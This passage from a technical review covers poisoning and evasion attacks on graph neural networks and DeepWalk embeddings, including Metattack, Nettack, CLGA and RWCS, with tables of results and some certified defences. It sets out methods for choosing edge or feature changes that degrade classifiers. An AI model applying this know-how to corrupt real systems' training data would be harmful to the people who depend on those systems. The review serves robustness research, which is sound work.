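Because the test labels are hidden, one version of the attack, Meta-Train, raises the loss on the labelled nodes instead. Zügner and Günnemann argue that a model with a high training error will probably generalise badly too. They add that an overfitted model can have a low training loss and still fail on new nodes. This happens in the three-node example, where the model trained on the altered graph still classifies L correctly, with exactly the same loss as before, but misclassifies both unlabelled nodes.

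The other version, Meta-Self, uses the transductive setting. The attacker trains a surrogate on the clean graph, predicts the labels of the unlabelled nodes and computes its loss as if these predictions were true, which is a form of self-training. In each training run, the surrogate is still trained on the known labels alone, as the victim would be. Zügner and Günnemann label 10% of the nodes, so on Cora-ML the attacker's loss covers about 2,529 nodes with Meta-Self and 281 with Meta-Train.

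Errors in the predicted labels hardly seem to weaken the attack. When Zügner and Günnemann gave it the true labels instead, it did slightly better on PolBlogs, no better on Citeseer and worse on Cora-ML.

### Cheaper approximations

Storing every training step takes a lot of memory. The simplest way to avoid this is a first-order approximation, which trains the surrogate and then differentiates with the final weights held fixed. This completely ignores how changes to the graph would alter the trained weights.

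Zügner and Günnemann also propose a heuristic that takes this fixed-weight gradient at every training step and adds up the results:

∇_A^meta ≈ Σ_t [ λ ∇_A L_train(θ_t; A) + (1 − λ) ∇_A L_self(θ_t; A) ].

L_self is the loss on the predicted labels, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. A-Meta-Train uses λ = 1, A-Meta-Self uses λ = 0 and A-Meta-Both uses λ = 0.5. The heuristic doesn't store the training steps or compute second derivatives, but it still needs a gradient for every pair of nodes, so memory grows with N². Zügner and Günnemann put the practical limit at about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. On PubMed, which is about that size, A-Meta-Self raised the GCN's misclassification rate from 13.8% to 16.4% by changing 5% of the edges.

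A-Meta-Self uses less memory than Meta-Self but is not necessarily faster. In *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured 17.6 GB and 114 seconds for Meta-Self on Citeseer, against 7.9 GB and 368 seconds for A-Meta-Self. Their own attack, DGA, needed 1.3 GB and 14 seconds. It gives every possible edge a probability, adjusts all the probabilities together by gradient descent, imitates retraining with a single step, and then samples as many flips as the budget allows. With a budget of 5% of edges, DGA matched Meta-Self on Citeseer but was weaker on Cora, where a GCN's accuracy was 78.1% under DGA and 75.5% under Meta-Self, and much weaker on PolBlogs.

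### Results at 5% of edges

The table gives the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on the altered graph. DICE is a random baseline that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, using the true labels of all nodes. Zügner and Günnemann turned Nettack into a global attack by picking a new random target for each change.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
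|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| First-order approximation | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| Nettack, random targets | not finished in three days | 31.9 | not finished in three days |
| A-Meta-Train | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
| A-Meta-Both | 20.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| Meta-gradient with true labels | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 |

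Meta-Self was the strongest realistic attack on all three graphs. On Cora-ML it caused about 200 additional errors with 399 edge changes, or about one error for every two changes. The first-order approximation had almost no effect, which suggests that the gradient through the weights is essential to this attack. DGA complicates that conclusion, because its better variant also drops this term and still matched Meta-Self on Citeseer.

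The attack does much more damage with a larger budget. With 1% of edges changed, Meta-Self raised the error on Cora-ML only from 16.6% to 17.0%. With 10% changed, Meta-Self raised it to 34.5% and Meta-Train to 37.3%. Column Network was less affected than the GCN. With 5% of edges changed, its error on Cora-ML rose from 17.3% to 20.3%.

On Citeseer, Zügner and Günnemann also compared the poisoned models with logistic regression on the node features alone. The GCN and Column Network were both more accurate than this classifier on the clean graph but less accurate once Meta-Self had changed 5% of the edges, so ignoring the graph would then have given higher accuracy. However, a small drop was enough to cause this. The features-only classifier's accuracy must have been between 67.8% (Column Network after the attack) and 71.5% (the GCN before it), so the edges had been adding at most about four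 percentage points.

The attack did less damage when the attacker saw only part of the graph. Zügner and Günnemann ran it on a subgraph with 30% of the nodes, built outwards from the labelled ones, and copied the changes into the full graph. At a budget of 10%, the GCN's error on Cora-ML rose to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% when the attacker saw the full graph. On Citeseer it rose from 28.5% to 28.7%, which is within the margin of error.

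### The damage is in the learned weights

To find out where the damage comes from, Zügner and Günnemann trained one set of weights on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a poisoned version with 25% of its edges modified. They then tested each set of weights on the other graph.

The clean weights reached an accuracy of 0.85 on the clean graph and 0.83 on the poisoned one. The poisoned weights reached only 0.52 on the clean graph and less than 0.5 on the poisoned one. The altered edges therefore do their harm mainly during training, by leading the model to bad weights, as the edge between L and M did in the small example, and do little harm at prediction time.

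Metattack is thus a poisoning attack in a stricter sense than Nettack, whose direct attacks worked whether or not the victim retrained. The same changes to Cora-ML, made after training, would have raised the misclassification rate by about two percentage points. A victim who discovers the attack therefore has to retrain the model as well as restore the original edges.

### Which edges the attack changes

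On Cora-ML, Meta-Self mostly added edges between nodes of different classes:

| Change | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edge deleted | 15.3% | 3.9% |
| Edge added | 9.4% | 71.4% |

This is expected on a graph with strong homophily, but it can't be the whole explanation. DICE uses the true labels to make only changes of this kind, yet it raised the error on Cora-ML by just 1.4 points. Zügner and Günnemann also examined node degrees, the distance between nodes before the attack linked them, and the number of shortest paths through the new edges. They found only a slight preference for distant nodes with few neighbours, and did not explain why these particular edges were so harmful.

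Yoon, In and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, found a much clearer pattern on Citeseer, where nearly every edge that Metattack added or removed involved at least one labelled node. With 5% of edges changed, Metattack made about 182 flips, and on average only 0.5 of them joined or separated two unlabelled nodes, even though such pairs make up 81% of all possible pairs when 10% of nodes are labelled.

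They trace this to the surrogate's training loss, which covers only the labelled nodes. An edge far from any labelled node can't change that loss, so it has no effect on the weights and gets a low score. When they held the surrogate's weights constant, the flips spread out more evenly, but the attack became weaker.

Yoon and colleagues regard the pattern as a bias that restricts the search, and their attack, Metacon, corrects for it by giving the unlabelled nodes a role in the surrogate's training. It adds a contrastive loss, which rewards the surrogate for giving a node similar outputs in the original graph and in a randomly altered copy, and for giving different nodes different outputs. A cheaper version, Metacon-D, works on the columns of the output matrix instead of comparing all pairs of nodes. This table shows the accuracy of a GCN after 5% of the edges had changed:

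| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 73.9 | 95.0 | 85.3 |
| Metattack | 76.9 | 65.9 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| Metacon-D | 75.3 | 63.9 | 75.2 | 75.7 |

The correction helps by only 0.7 to 2 percentage points, with standard deviations of around one point. Spreading the changes isn't useful in itself. An attack based on projected gradient descent, which doesn't differentiate through training, made about two thirds of its flips between unlabelled nodes and left accuracy on Citeseer at 73.3%, almost the clean level. Together with the weight-swap experiment, this suggests that Metattack works largely because it concentrates its changes on labelled nodes, from which the victim learns its weights.

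### Changing edges and features together

In an appendix to the 2019 paper, Zügner and Günnemann extend the attack to node features. They tested this only on Citeseer, the one graph in their experiments with binary features, where switching a word on or off is the same kind of operation as flipping an edge. At each step, the attack computes meta-gradients for both A and X and makes the single change with the highest score. Flipping an edge or a word counts as one change, and the total is limited to 10% of the number of edges, or about 376 changes. The degree test applies only to the edges.

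| Attack on Citeseer | GCN error (%) | Column Network error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 ± 0.9 | 28.3 ± 0.8 |
| Edges and features | 37.2 ± 1.1 | 34.2 ± 0.7 |
| Edges only | 38.6 ± 1.0 | 35.3 ± 0.7 |

The joint attack was slightly weaker than the attack on edges alone. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit from changing features too. Zügner and Günnemann attribute the result to counting edge and word changes equally toward the attacker's limit, since they would expect an edge change to have more effect. They suggest that future work should weight the two differently.

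Counting word and edge changes equally against the budget can't fully explain a weaker result. The joint attack could have used the whole budget on edges, so a perfect search could never have done worse than the edge-only attack on the loss being maximized. If the difference is real, the attack must have chosen word changes that looked better than they were, probably because it scores changes by extrapolation. Citeseer has 7.8 million feature entries and only 2.2 million pairs of nodes, so many more word changes than edge changes could score too high by accident. Nettack, which compares the two kinds of change by their exact effect on its surrogate, was stronger with both than with edges alone. The appendix doesn't include the number of word changes or a features-only attack for comparison, so it can't settle the question.

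Such joint tests are still rare. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) reports a newer one, on graphs whose nodes carry real text. The study changed 20% of the edges with Metattack, then altered the texts with existing attacks on language models. On PubMed, with features from the text-embedding model E5-Large, a GCN had about 93.1% accuracy on clean data. Altered edges alone reduced it to 84.7%, rewritten sentences alone to 88.7%, and both together to 77.1%. The combined loss of 16 points is larger than the 12.7-point sum of the separate losses.

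This was the largest effect they found. With simple word-count features on Cora, the same rewriting lowered accuracy by only another 0.3 points after Metattack, and in a few other cases the altered text made the model slightly more accurate. The text changes were also made in addition to the full edge budget, so the experiment shows that an attacker who can do more may cause more damage, but not that a fixed budget is better split between text and edges. Ma and colleagues propose choosing greedily between text and edge changes as future work, which is essentially the rule already tested with words in the 2019 appendix.

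### Newer tests of Metattack

Metattack is still a standard test for defences. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), for example, used it in *RGDM* to alter 25% of a graph's edges. However, results vary so much between studies that a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of the attack's strength. With 5% of edges changed on Cora, Yoon and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report similar falls in the GCN's accuracy, from 83.6% to 76.9% and 75.5% respectively. Their results differ more for the graph attention network (GAT), a model that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Yoon and colleagues report a fall from 83.8% to 78.7%, while Liu and colleagues report a fall from 84.1% to only 83.6%. Ma and colleagues changed 20% of the edges on Cora and found that a GCN's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 74.6%, a smaller loss than the other two groups found at 5%.

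Ma and colleagues also tested whether better features protect a model. On a set of computer science papers from 2023 or later, Metattack lowered the accuracy of a GCN with older word-vector features by 6.7 points. The drop was only 3.1 points with features from TAPE, where GPT-3.5 writes explanations of each paper and a smaller language model turns them into features. Richer features probably help because the model depends less on a node's neighbours. But they don't protect a model reliably. On PubMed, a GCN with features from the language model LLaMA-2 was less accurate under attack than one with plain word weights.

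These experiments all measure particular attacks, so a stronger one could do more damage. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead proves a limit on what any edge-poisoning attack can achieve against its method. The method divides the edges into k groups, trains a separate classifier on each group and lets the classifiers vote. Adding or deleting one edge affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote. Ignoring ties, r edge changes therefore cannot overturn a lead of 2r votes.

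Graphs have few edges to divide. With 800 groups, Cora-ML has only about 10 edges in each, and a classifier trained on so few is no better than one that ignores the graph. Gosch and colleagues solve this with self-training, which Meta-Self also uses for attack. Each classifier predicts which nodes belong to the same class and adds edges between them before the final round of training. This raised the guaranteed accuracy above that of a features-only model. They treat that model's accuracy as the minimum for a useful result because edge changes can't affect it.

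The guarantee still falls short of the usual test, a 5% budget, which allows 399 edge changes on Cora-ML. With 800 votes, it can cover at most 400 changes, and only for nodes on which all the classifiers agree. It also assumes that the attacker can't alter the features, which determine each edge's group, so it doesn't cover joint attacks.

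## Attacking embeddings learned without labels or features

Nettack and Metattack both use labels to find harmful changes, and start from a model that uses node features. Many graph methods need neither labels nor features. They learn a node embedding, a short vector for each node, from the edges alone, and people then use the same vectors for several tasks, such as classifying nodes or predicting missing links. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) attacks DeepWalk, the best-known of these methods. Comparing this attack with Nettack and Metattack helps show how much labels and features matter to both the attacker and the victim.

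### From random walks to a matrix

In 2014, Bryan Perozzi and colleagues introduced DeepWalk, which adapts a method for learning word vectors from text. DeepWalk starts at a node, moves to a random neighbour, then to a random neighbour of that node, and so on. It treats each walk as a sentence and each node as a word, and gives similar vectors to nodes that often appear close together in the walks. To predict the topics of papers, a user then trains a separate classifier, usually logistic regression, on the vectors of the labelled papers.

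The attacker wants to add or remove f edges so that the vectors are as poor as possible after training:

max_{A′} L(A′, Z*), where Z* = argmin_Z L(A′, Z).

Z holds the vectors of all nodes and L is DeepWalk's own training loss. This is a nested problem like poisoning a classifier, but without labels. Metattack handles the nesting by differentiating through training. That doesn't work directly for DeepWalk, because training begins with randomly sampled walks. Flipping an edge changes which walks can occur, and a random sample of walks has no derivative with respect to an edge.

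Bojchevski and Günnemann avoid the walks by using a result that Qiu and colleagues published in 2018. Under certain assumptions, DeepWalk is equivalent to factorising the matrix M̂ = log(max(M, 1)), where

M = ( vol(A) / (T·b) ) · ( P + P² + … + P^T ) · D^(−1) and P = D^(−1)A.

D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, this time without self-links, and vol(A) is the sum of all degrees. The entry of P^r for nodes i and j is the probability that a walker starting at i is at j after r steps. T is the window size, the largest number of steps at which two nodes count as close. Apart from the constant b, a setting of the training method, M_ij therefore compares how often a walker from i reaches j within the window with how often a walker reaches j in the long run. The logarithm turns entries below 1 into zeros.

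The best K-dimensional vectors come from the K largest singular values of M̂, which measure how much of the matrix each dimension captures. The loss that remains after training is what the other dimensions would have captured:

L = ( Σ_{p>K} σ_p² )^(1/2),

with the singular values σ_p in decreasing order. This formula already assumes the best possible vectors for the given graph, so the inner training problem disappears and only the attacker's problem is left. In effect, the attacker looks for edges that make the graph harder to compress into K numbers per node.

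### Scoring an edge through eigenvalues

Computing this loss exactly for every possible flip would mean decomposing a large matrix each time. Bojchevski and Günnemann estimate the effect of a flip from the eigenvalues of the clean graph instead. They use the solutions of

A u = λ D u,

which determine the singular values up to a bound. In this form, flipping one edge adds or subtracts a few entries in A and D. The more usual normalised matrix D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) would be harder to work with, because a change in one node's degree rescales all of that node's entries.

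Let λ_y be the y-th eigenvalue and u_y its eigenvector, scaled so that u_yᵀ D u_y = 1. Flipping the edge between i and j changes the eigenvalue by approximately

Δλ_y = Δw_ij ( 2 u_yi u_yj − λ_y ( u_yi² + u_yj² ) ),

where Δw_ij is +1 for an added edge and −1 for a removed one. Suppose that λ_y is 0.9 and that both nodes have the entry 0.1 in the eigenvector. Adding an edge between them raises the eigenvalue by 0.002. If one entry is 0.1 and the other is −0.1, as it might be for nodes in two separate communities, the new edge lowers the eigenvalue by 0.038. The calculation takes the same few operations however large the graph is.

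The new eigenvalues give an upper bound on each singular value of the matrix sum in M,

σ_p ≤ (1 / d_min) · | λ′ + λ′² + … + λ′^T |,

where d_min is the smallest degree in the altered graph. The attacker sorts these bounds, drops the K largest and puts the rest into the loss. This leaves out the logarithm in M̂, because no known result describes how it changes the singular values.

Despite these shortcuts, the closed-form estimate had a correlation of 0.90 with the true loss on 20,000 random candidate flips in Cora-ML, compared with only 0.11 for a version based on the gradient of the loss. Both use eigenvalue perturbation, but only the closed form estimates the effect of a whole flip. Nettack's exact edge scores have the same advantage.

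The search is simpler than Nettack's. The attacker draws 20,000 random pairs of unlinked nodes as candidates for new edges. Every existing edge is a candidate for removal except one per node, which is kept so that no node loses all its links. The attacker scores each flip once, then makes the f best. Bojchevski and Günnemann found no benefit in recomputing the eigenvalues between flips.

They then retrained DeepWalk on the altered graph and used node classification to check the quality of the vectors. On PolBlogs, adding about 1,000 edges (6%) lowered classification performance by more than 23%, while removing edges did less harm. On Cora-ML, the attack did up to about 5% more damage than the strongest simple alternative. It still worked, though less well, when the attacker could not touch half of the nodes.

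### Targeting one node requires labels again

The general attack doesn't use class labels, but an attacker who wants DeepWalk's users to misclassify a particular node needs a loss that does. Bojchevski and Günnemann first train logistic regression on the clean vectors. For each possible flip at the target node, they estimate the target's new vector, feed it to this classifier and compute the classification margin. They choose the flips with the smallest margins, averaging over ten classifiers to reduce the effect of chance.

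This requires estimating how the eigenvectors change as well as the eigenvalues. That takes more computation, but the slowest part doesn't depend on the flip, so the attacker does it only once. The whole calculation takes a few minutes. The attacker keeps the classifier fixed during the search, although the victim will train a new one on the new vectors. An exact treatment would have three nested levels (the attack, the embedding and the classifier), which the paper leaves for future work.

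When allowed as many flips as the target's degree plus three, the attack caused 77.89% of Cora-ML nodes to be misclassified on average, compared with 33.64% for random flips. Every node was a potential target, so both figures probably include some nodes that the classifier already got wrong. Nodes with many neighbours were harder to attack, and the simple alternatives failed completely on the highest-degree nodes.

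Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, attacked DeepWalk at about the same time. They used no labels because their goal was to disrupt link prediction. They also started from the matrix form, but did obtain a gradient. At the best factorisation, each node's vector solves a least-squares problem, and the condition for that solution shows how the vector moves when an entry of the matrix changes. They treated edges as weights between 0 and 1, followed the gradient, and then converted the weights closest to 0 or 1 into deletions or additions.

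To make nodes i and j look more similar, the attack tends to link i to the neighbours of j, and j to the neighbours of i. If the attacker can't change either node's own edges, the attack links their neighbours to each other. When the attacker could change those edges, a simple heuristic that links i and j to important nearby nodes worked about as well as the full method.

### How the two problems differ

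| | Node classifier such as a GCN | DeepWalk |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's objective | More classification errors, on one node or overall | Higher embedding loss, or errors on one node |
| Labels used in the attack | Labels of the training nodes | None in the general attack; the targeted attack trains a classifier |
| Possible changes | Edges and features | Edges only |
| What the victim retrains | One model that learns from labels, features and edges together | The embedding, then a separate classifier |
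| Measure of success | Classification accuracy or margin | Embedding loss, node classification and link prediction |

A higher embedding loss doesn't guarantee more misclassified nodes. Among the simple alternatives that Bojchevski and Günnemann tried, removing edges between high-degree nodes raised the loss most but wasn't the most harmful to classification. They stress that classification is only a proxy for their attack's success, whereas Nettack and Metattack are designed to cause misclassification.

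Labels also affect which nodes an attacker targets. Yoon and colleagues found that Metattack concentrates on labelled nodes, which happens because its surrogate trains only on them. Labelled nodes have no special role when DeepWalk learns its vectors, and matter only when the user later trains the classifier.

An attacker can alter a node's features as well as its edges, but the features can also protect the node. A GCN's prediction for a paper still depends partly on the paper's own words after an attacker adds misleading citations. DeepWalk uses only edges, so replacing a paper's citations replaces all the information the method uses about that paper.

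### Classifier attacks tested on DeepWalk

If the two problems were completely separate, edges chosen to fool a GCN should do little harm to DeepWalk. Zügner and colleagues found the opposite for targeted attacks. They let Nettack change only edges and gave it a budget of degree + 2. The share of targets that a classifier trained on DeepWalk vectors got right fell from 0.84 to 0.02 on Cora-ML, from 0.76 to 0.01 on Citeseer and from 0.92 to 0.06 on PolBlogs. (The clean figures follow the conference poster, since the preprint appears to swap them with those for Column Network.)

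Nettack thus seems at least as effective against DeepWalk as the targeted attack designed for DeepWalk, although the two tests chose their target nodes differently. Both attacks can replace most of a node's neighbourhood, and a paper that cites mostly papers on another topic will mislead nearly any method that relies on edges. The influencer version of Nettack, which can't change the target, was much weaker. It lowered the share to 0.59 on Cora-ML and 0.48 on Citeseer, and had almost no effect on PolBlogs, where the share was 0.91.

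The results for global attacks are less regular. The table shows how many percentage points the misclassification rate rose after Zügner and Günnemann changed 5% of the edges. DICE is again the random baseline that knows the true labels.

| Graph | DICE, GCN | DICE, DeepWalk | Metattack, GCN | Metattack, DeepWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 1.4 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Citeseer | 0.4 | 4.3 | 6.1 | −0.2 |
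| PolBlogs | 4.8 | 4.9 | 16.1 | 53.7 |

DICE is useful here because it wasn't tuned to either model. It harmed DeepWalk more than the GCN on the two citation graphs and on PubMed, where it raised the error by 3.3 points for DeepWalk and 1.5 for the GCN. On PolBlogs, which has no features, it harmed both models almost equally. We would expect this pattern if features help a GCN withstand bad edges, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the models differ in other ways too.

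Metattack's effect on DeepWalk is much harder to explain. On Cora-ML, the attack was about as strong as against the GCN, raising DeepWalk's error from 20.3% to 28.1%. On Citeseer, it had almost no effect (34.8% before and 34.6% after), and DICE was far more harmful. On PolBlogs, it raised the error from 5.3% to 59.0%, which is worse than random guessing between two classes of similar size.

In another experiment in the same paper, Zügner and Günnemann trained Metattack's surrogate for only 10 steps instead of 100, and the pattern reversed. DeepWalk's error rose to 45.6% on Citeseer but only to 16.8% on PolBlogs. This makes it doubtful that the datasets differed because Metattack's edges depend on the words in Citeseer papers, which DeepWalk ignores, while on PolBlogs both models depend on the same links. The number of surrogate training steps has nothing to do with DeepWalk, yet it can determine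 whether the attack badly harms DeepWalk or leaves it unharmed. A single transfer result is therefore weak evidence about either the attack or DeepWalk.

### DeepWalk attacks tested on classifiers

The effect in the other direction is smaller. Bojchevski and Günnemann removed the edges that their general attack ranked highest and trained other models on the remaining graph. On Citeseer, removing 500 edges (13.6%) lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification performance, by 11.5% for DeepWalk and 8.6% for a GCN. Removing the 500 most central edges lowered the GCN's score by only 1.4%.

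The GCN results on Cora-ML look more like noise than a consistent effect. The attack lowered performance by 3.3% when it removed 250 edges, but by only 2.3% when it removed 500. Removing the 250 most central edges instead lowered performance by 6.3%, but removing the 500 most central lowered it by only 0.6%. The paper also describes its graphs as having no features, so this GCN may not have used Cora-ML's word features, which would make it easier to harm by changing edges.

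In *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) later tested the DeepWalk attack and Metattack against both a GCN and DeepWalk on Cora. As the budget grew from 1% to 10% of edges, the GCN's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 79.5% under the DeepWalk attack and from 78.3% to 63.3% under Metattack. Metattack was also stronger against DeepWalk itself, whose accuracy with 10% of edges changed was 55.5% under Metattack and 62.8% under the attack designed for it.

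On this graph, the attack that used labels and features transferred well, while the one that used neither did not. The labels, the features or the attacks' different algorithms could explain this. Separating these causes requires attacks that use labels but not features, or features but not labels.

### Labels without features

*VIKING* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2021) added labels to an attack on graphs without features. It attacks homophily directly, without computing an embedding. For each node, it calculates the share of neighbours that have the same label, and it scores a flip by how much it lowers these shares over the whole graph. The main version uses the true labels of all nodes, including those that a real attacker wouldn't know.

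The table shows the accuracy of a classifier trained on DeepWalk vectors after 1,000 flips on Cora-ML, equal to about an eighth of its edges. The label-free attack is by Bojchevski and Günnemann.

| Attack | Adding edges | Removing edges | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random flips | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Label-free attack | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| VIKING | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

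Labels made a large difference when the attacker added edges, where the label-free attack was weaker than random flips. When the attacker removed edges, the label-free attack was slightly better than the one that used labels. This is plausible for a citation graph, because most existing edges join papers on the same topic. An attacker who removes important edges will usually remove helpful ones without knowing any labels, but adding a harmful edge requires some idea of which papers are on different topics.

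With both kinds of flip, using labels made the attack four points stronger against DeepWalk and two points stronger against a GCN. The GCN's accuracy was 0.79 on the clean graph, 0.74 under the label-free attack and 0.72 under VIKING, which uses labels. Gupta and Chakraborty also tested a more realistic version that is given only 10% of the labels and predicts the rest from DeepWalk vectors. They describe its results as comparable to the full version's.

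### Features without labels

Graph contrastive learning trains an encoder, usually a GCN, on edges and features but without labels. Each training step makes two randomly altered copies of the graph, for example by dropping some edges and hiding some features. It then compares the node vectors from the two copies with a contrastive loss much like the one in Metacon. As with DeepWalk, the user then trains a simple classifier on the finished vectors.

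Zhang and colleagues propose CLGA, an attack designed to maximize this loss. It trains the encoder, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the edges in each of the two copies, and adds the two gradients together. When the random alterations leave an edge in only one copy, making the copies more alike would lower the loss, so the edge has large, misleading gradients of opposite sign in the two copies. Adding the gradients largely cancels this effect. CLGA repeats the calculation for several random pairs of copies, adds or removes the edge whose total gradient is largest in the direction that raises the loss, and retrains the encoder before choosing the next edge.

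CLGA leaves the features unchanged, even though the encoder uses them. Zhang and colleagues explain that some graphs have no features. An attacker without labels could in principle change both the graph structure and the features. *Toward Enhanced Robustness in Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning* (2022) considers changing both while training a more robust encoder, but alters only the features because changing both requires a lot of computation.

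Zhang and colleagues tested CLGA and earlier attacks on a contrastive method called GCA. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression on GCA's vectors after each attack changed 10% of the edges.

| Attack | Labels used | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk attack | None | 76.7 | 66.1 | 78.9 |
| CLGA | None | 68.1 | 53.7 | 77.3 |
| DICE | All | 72.4 | 52.5 | 73.9 |
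| Metattack | Training labels | 61.7 | 29.5 | 80.1 |

The paper gives no accuracy for the clean graphs, so the full damage is unknown. Still, the DeepWalk attack appears to have had little effect on the two citation graphs, where accuracy was slightly higher with 10% of edges changed than with 1%. CLGA, which also uses no labels, was much more effective. Some of its advantage may come from using features, but it also benefited from attacking the kind of model it was designed for.

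Comparing CLGA with Metattack is more informative about the effect of labels, since both attacks work through a GCN that uses features. Metattack lowered accuracy by 6 points more than CLGA did on Cora and by 24 points more on Citeseer. On Citeseer, even DICE's label-guided random changes slightly outperformed CLGA. On PolBlogs, however, Metattack was the weakest of the four attacks.

This advantage nearly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues used the same vectors for link prediction. They measured the result by AUC, the probability that the model scores a real link above a false one. With 10% of edges changed on Cora, the AUC was 0.842 under CLGA and 0.850 under Metattack. On Citeseer, the values were 0.861 and 0.854, respectively. Labels seem to help mainly by directing the attack at the task that depends on them, so they are much less useful to an attacker who wants to damage the vectors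 for every purpose.

*VGFL-SA* (2025), a more recent label-free attack, also uses a contrastive loss in place of labels. It targets graph models that several parties train together without pooling their data. The paper likewise states that attacks with labels should generally perform better, and it claims an advantage only over some other label-free attacks, on some measures.

### Whether training without labels protects the victim

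If attacks such as Metattack work by corrupting what a model learns from a few labelled nodes, an encoder that learns without labels could be safer. Some results support this. In *Self-Supervised Graph Learning via Spectral Bootstrapping and Laplacian-Based Augmentations* (2025), Metattack at a 5% budget reduced the accuracy of a GCN trained with labels from 81.3% to 50.3%. In the same comparison, the accuracy of six contrastive methods fell from between 80.2% and 85.2% to between 58.3% and 73.4%.

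The GCN's loss of 31 points is surprisingly large, given that other studies found losses of about 6 to 9 points on Cora at that budget. The comparison also favours the contrastive methods, because Metattack chooses its edges with a surrogate trained on labels, much like the GCN. A fair test of the contrastive methods would need an attack designed for them.

Guerranti, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods*, did this with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the model being attacked. They trained each encoder and its classifier on the clean graph, kept both fixed, and used full knowledge of their parameters to choose which edges to change. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost, as a percentage of its clean accuracy, when the attacker could change 5% of the edges. The GCN is the only model trained with labels throughout.

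| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 23.5 | 25.5 | 24.3 |
| GraphCL | 24.0 | 21.9 | 27.3 |
| GCA | 22.1 | 27.5 | 27.8 |
| DGI | 9.1 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

GraphCL and GCA were about as vulnerable as the GCN, so training without labels gave them no general protection. DGI's performance fell far less. Guerranti and colleagues suggest that this may be because DGI learns to distinguish the real graph from a deliberately corrupted one, instead of matching two altered copies, but they leave the question open. A stronger attack might still be effective against DGI. These were evasion attacks, so the results don't show how the encoders would perform if someone altered the graph before training, as Metattack and CLGA do.

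## Changing features alone, and what a feature change is worth against an edge change

Most of the attacks so far change edges, often between nodes that a real attacker wouldn't control. Someone who runs a few bot accounts can freely rewrite the bots' profiles, but can't make celebrities connect to them and knows little about the platform's classifier. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) studies an attacker in roughly this position.

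Ma, Ding and Mei assume an attacker who sees the graph but not the model's parameters or predictions, and who can't query the model. The attacker may alter the features of at most r nodes, each with no more than m links, which rules out the most highly connected nodes. The attack takes place after training and aims to lower accuracy over the whole graph, so it is a global evasion attack. The feature change is fixed in advance, with the same vector ε added to the features of every chosen node, so the attacker only has to choose the nodes.

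### Choosing nodes with a random walk

An attacker with access to the model could compute how much adding ε to each node's features raises the loss. Ma, Ding and Mei show that, under some assumptions, the attacker can rank the nodes without the model. They consider a GCN in which each node takes a plain average over itself and its neighbours, so each gets the weight 1/d. These weights are also the probabilities of a random walk that, at each step, stays put or moves to a neighbour, with every option equally likely.

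Let M be the matrix of these probabilities. In a GCN with L layers, the features of node i reach the prediction for node j in proportion to [M^L]_ji, the probability that a walker starting at j is at i after L steps. The expected rise in the total loss from altering node i is then approximately

δ_i = C · Σ_j [M^L]_ji.

C depends on the learned weights and on ε but is the same for every node, so the attacker can ignore it and pick the nodes with the largest sums. This strategy is called RWCS, for "random walk column sum".

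If a hub has three neighbours with no other links, and one walker starts at each of the four nodes, the expected number of walkers after two steps is 1.56 at the hub and 0.81 at each neighbour. Changing the hub's features should therefore raise the loss about twice as much as changing a neighbour's.

The derivation assumes that the classifier makes the same kinds of error at the same rates throughout the graph, and that every path through the network's non-linear steps is equally likely to be active. The ranking helps only if C is positive, meaning that ε pushes predictions in a harmful direction.

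### Why the highest scores are a poor choice

When Ma, Ding and Mei tested RWCS against a GCN on Citeseer, the loss rose almost linearly with ε, but accuracy soon stopped falling. The loss keeps growing as predictions for already misclassified nodes get worse, which doesn't lower accuracy any further. Nodes with high scores also tend to influence the same parts of the graph, so perturbing a second or third one often adds little to the attack.

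Suppose altering node p would cause ten errors, altering q nine and altering s six. If q's nine errors are all among p's ten, altering both p and q still causes only ten errors, while altering p and s causes sixteen if their errors don't overlap. Ma, Ding and Mei prove that the error rate approximately follows this pattern of diminishing returns when ε is large enough for single nodes to cause most of the errors and when nearby nodes are vulnerable to the same changes. For problems with this pattern, repeatedly adding the best next node is guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the best possible set.

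Their corrected strategy, GC-RWCS, works as follows:

1. For each node in the graph, mark the 30 nodes that influence it most, according to a four-step walk.
2. Choose the permitted node that has the most marks.
3. Delete the marks from every node that this choice influences, on the assumption that the model now misclassifies them.
4. Exclude the chosen node's direct neighbours, and return to the second step until r nodes have been chosen.

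### What altering 1% of the nodes achieved

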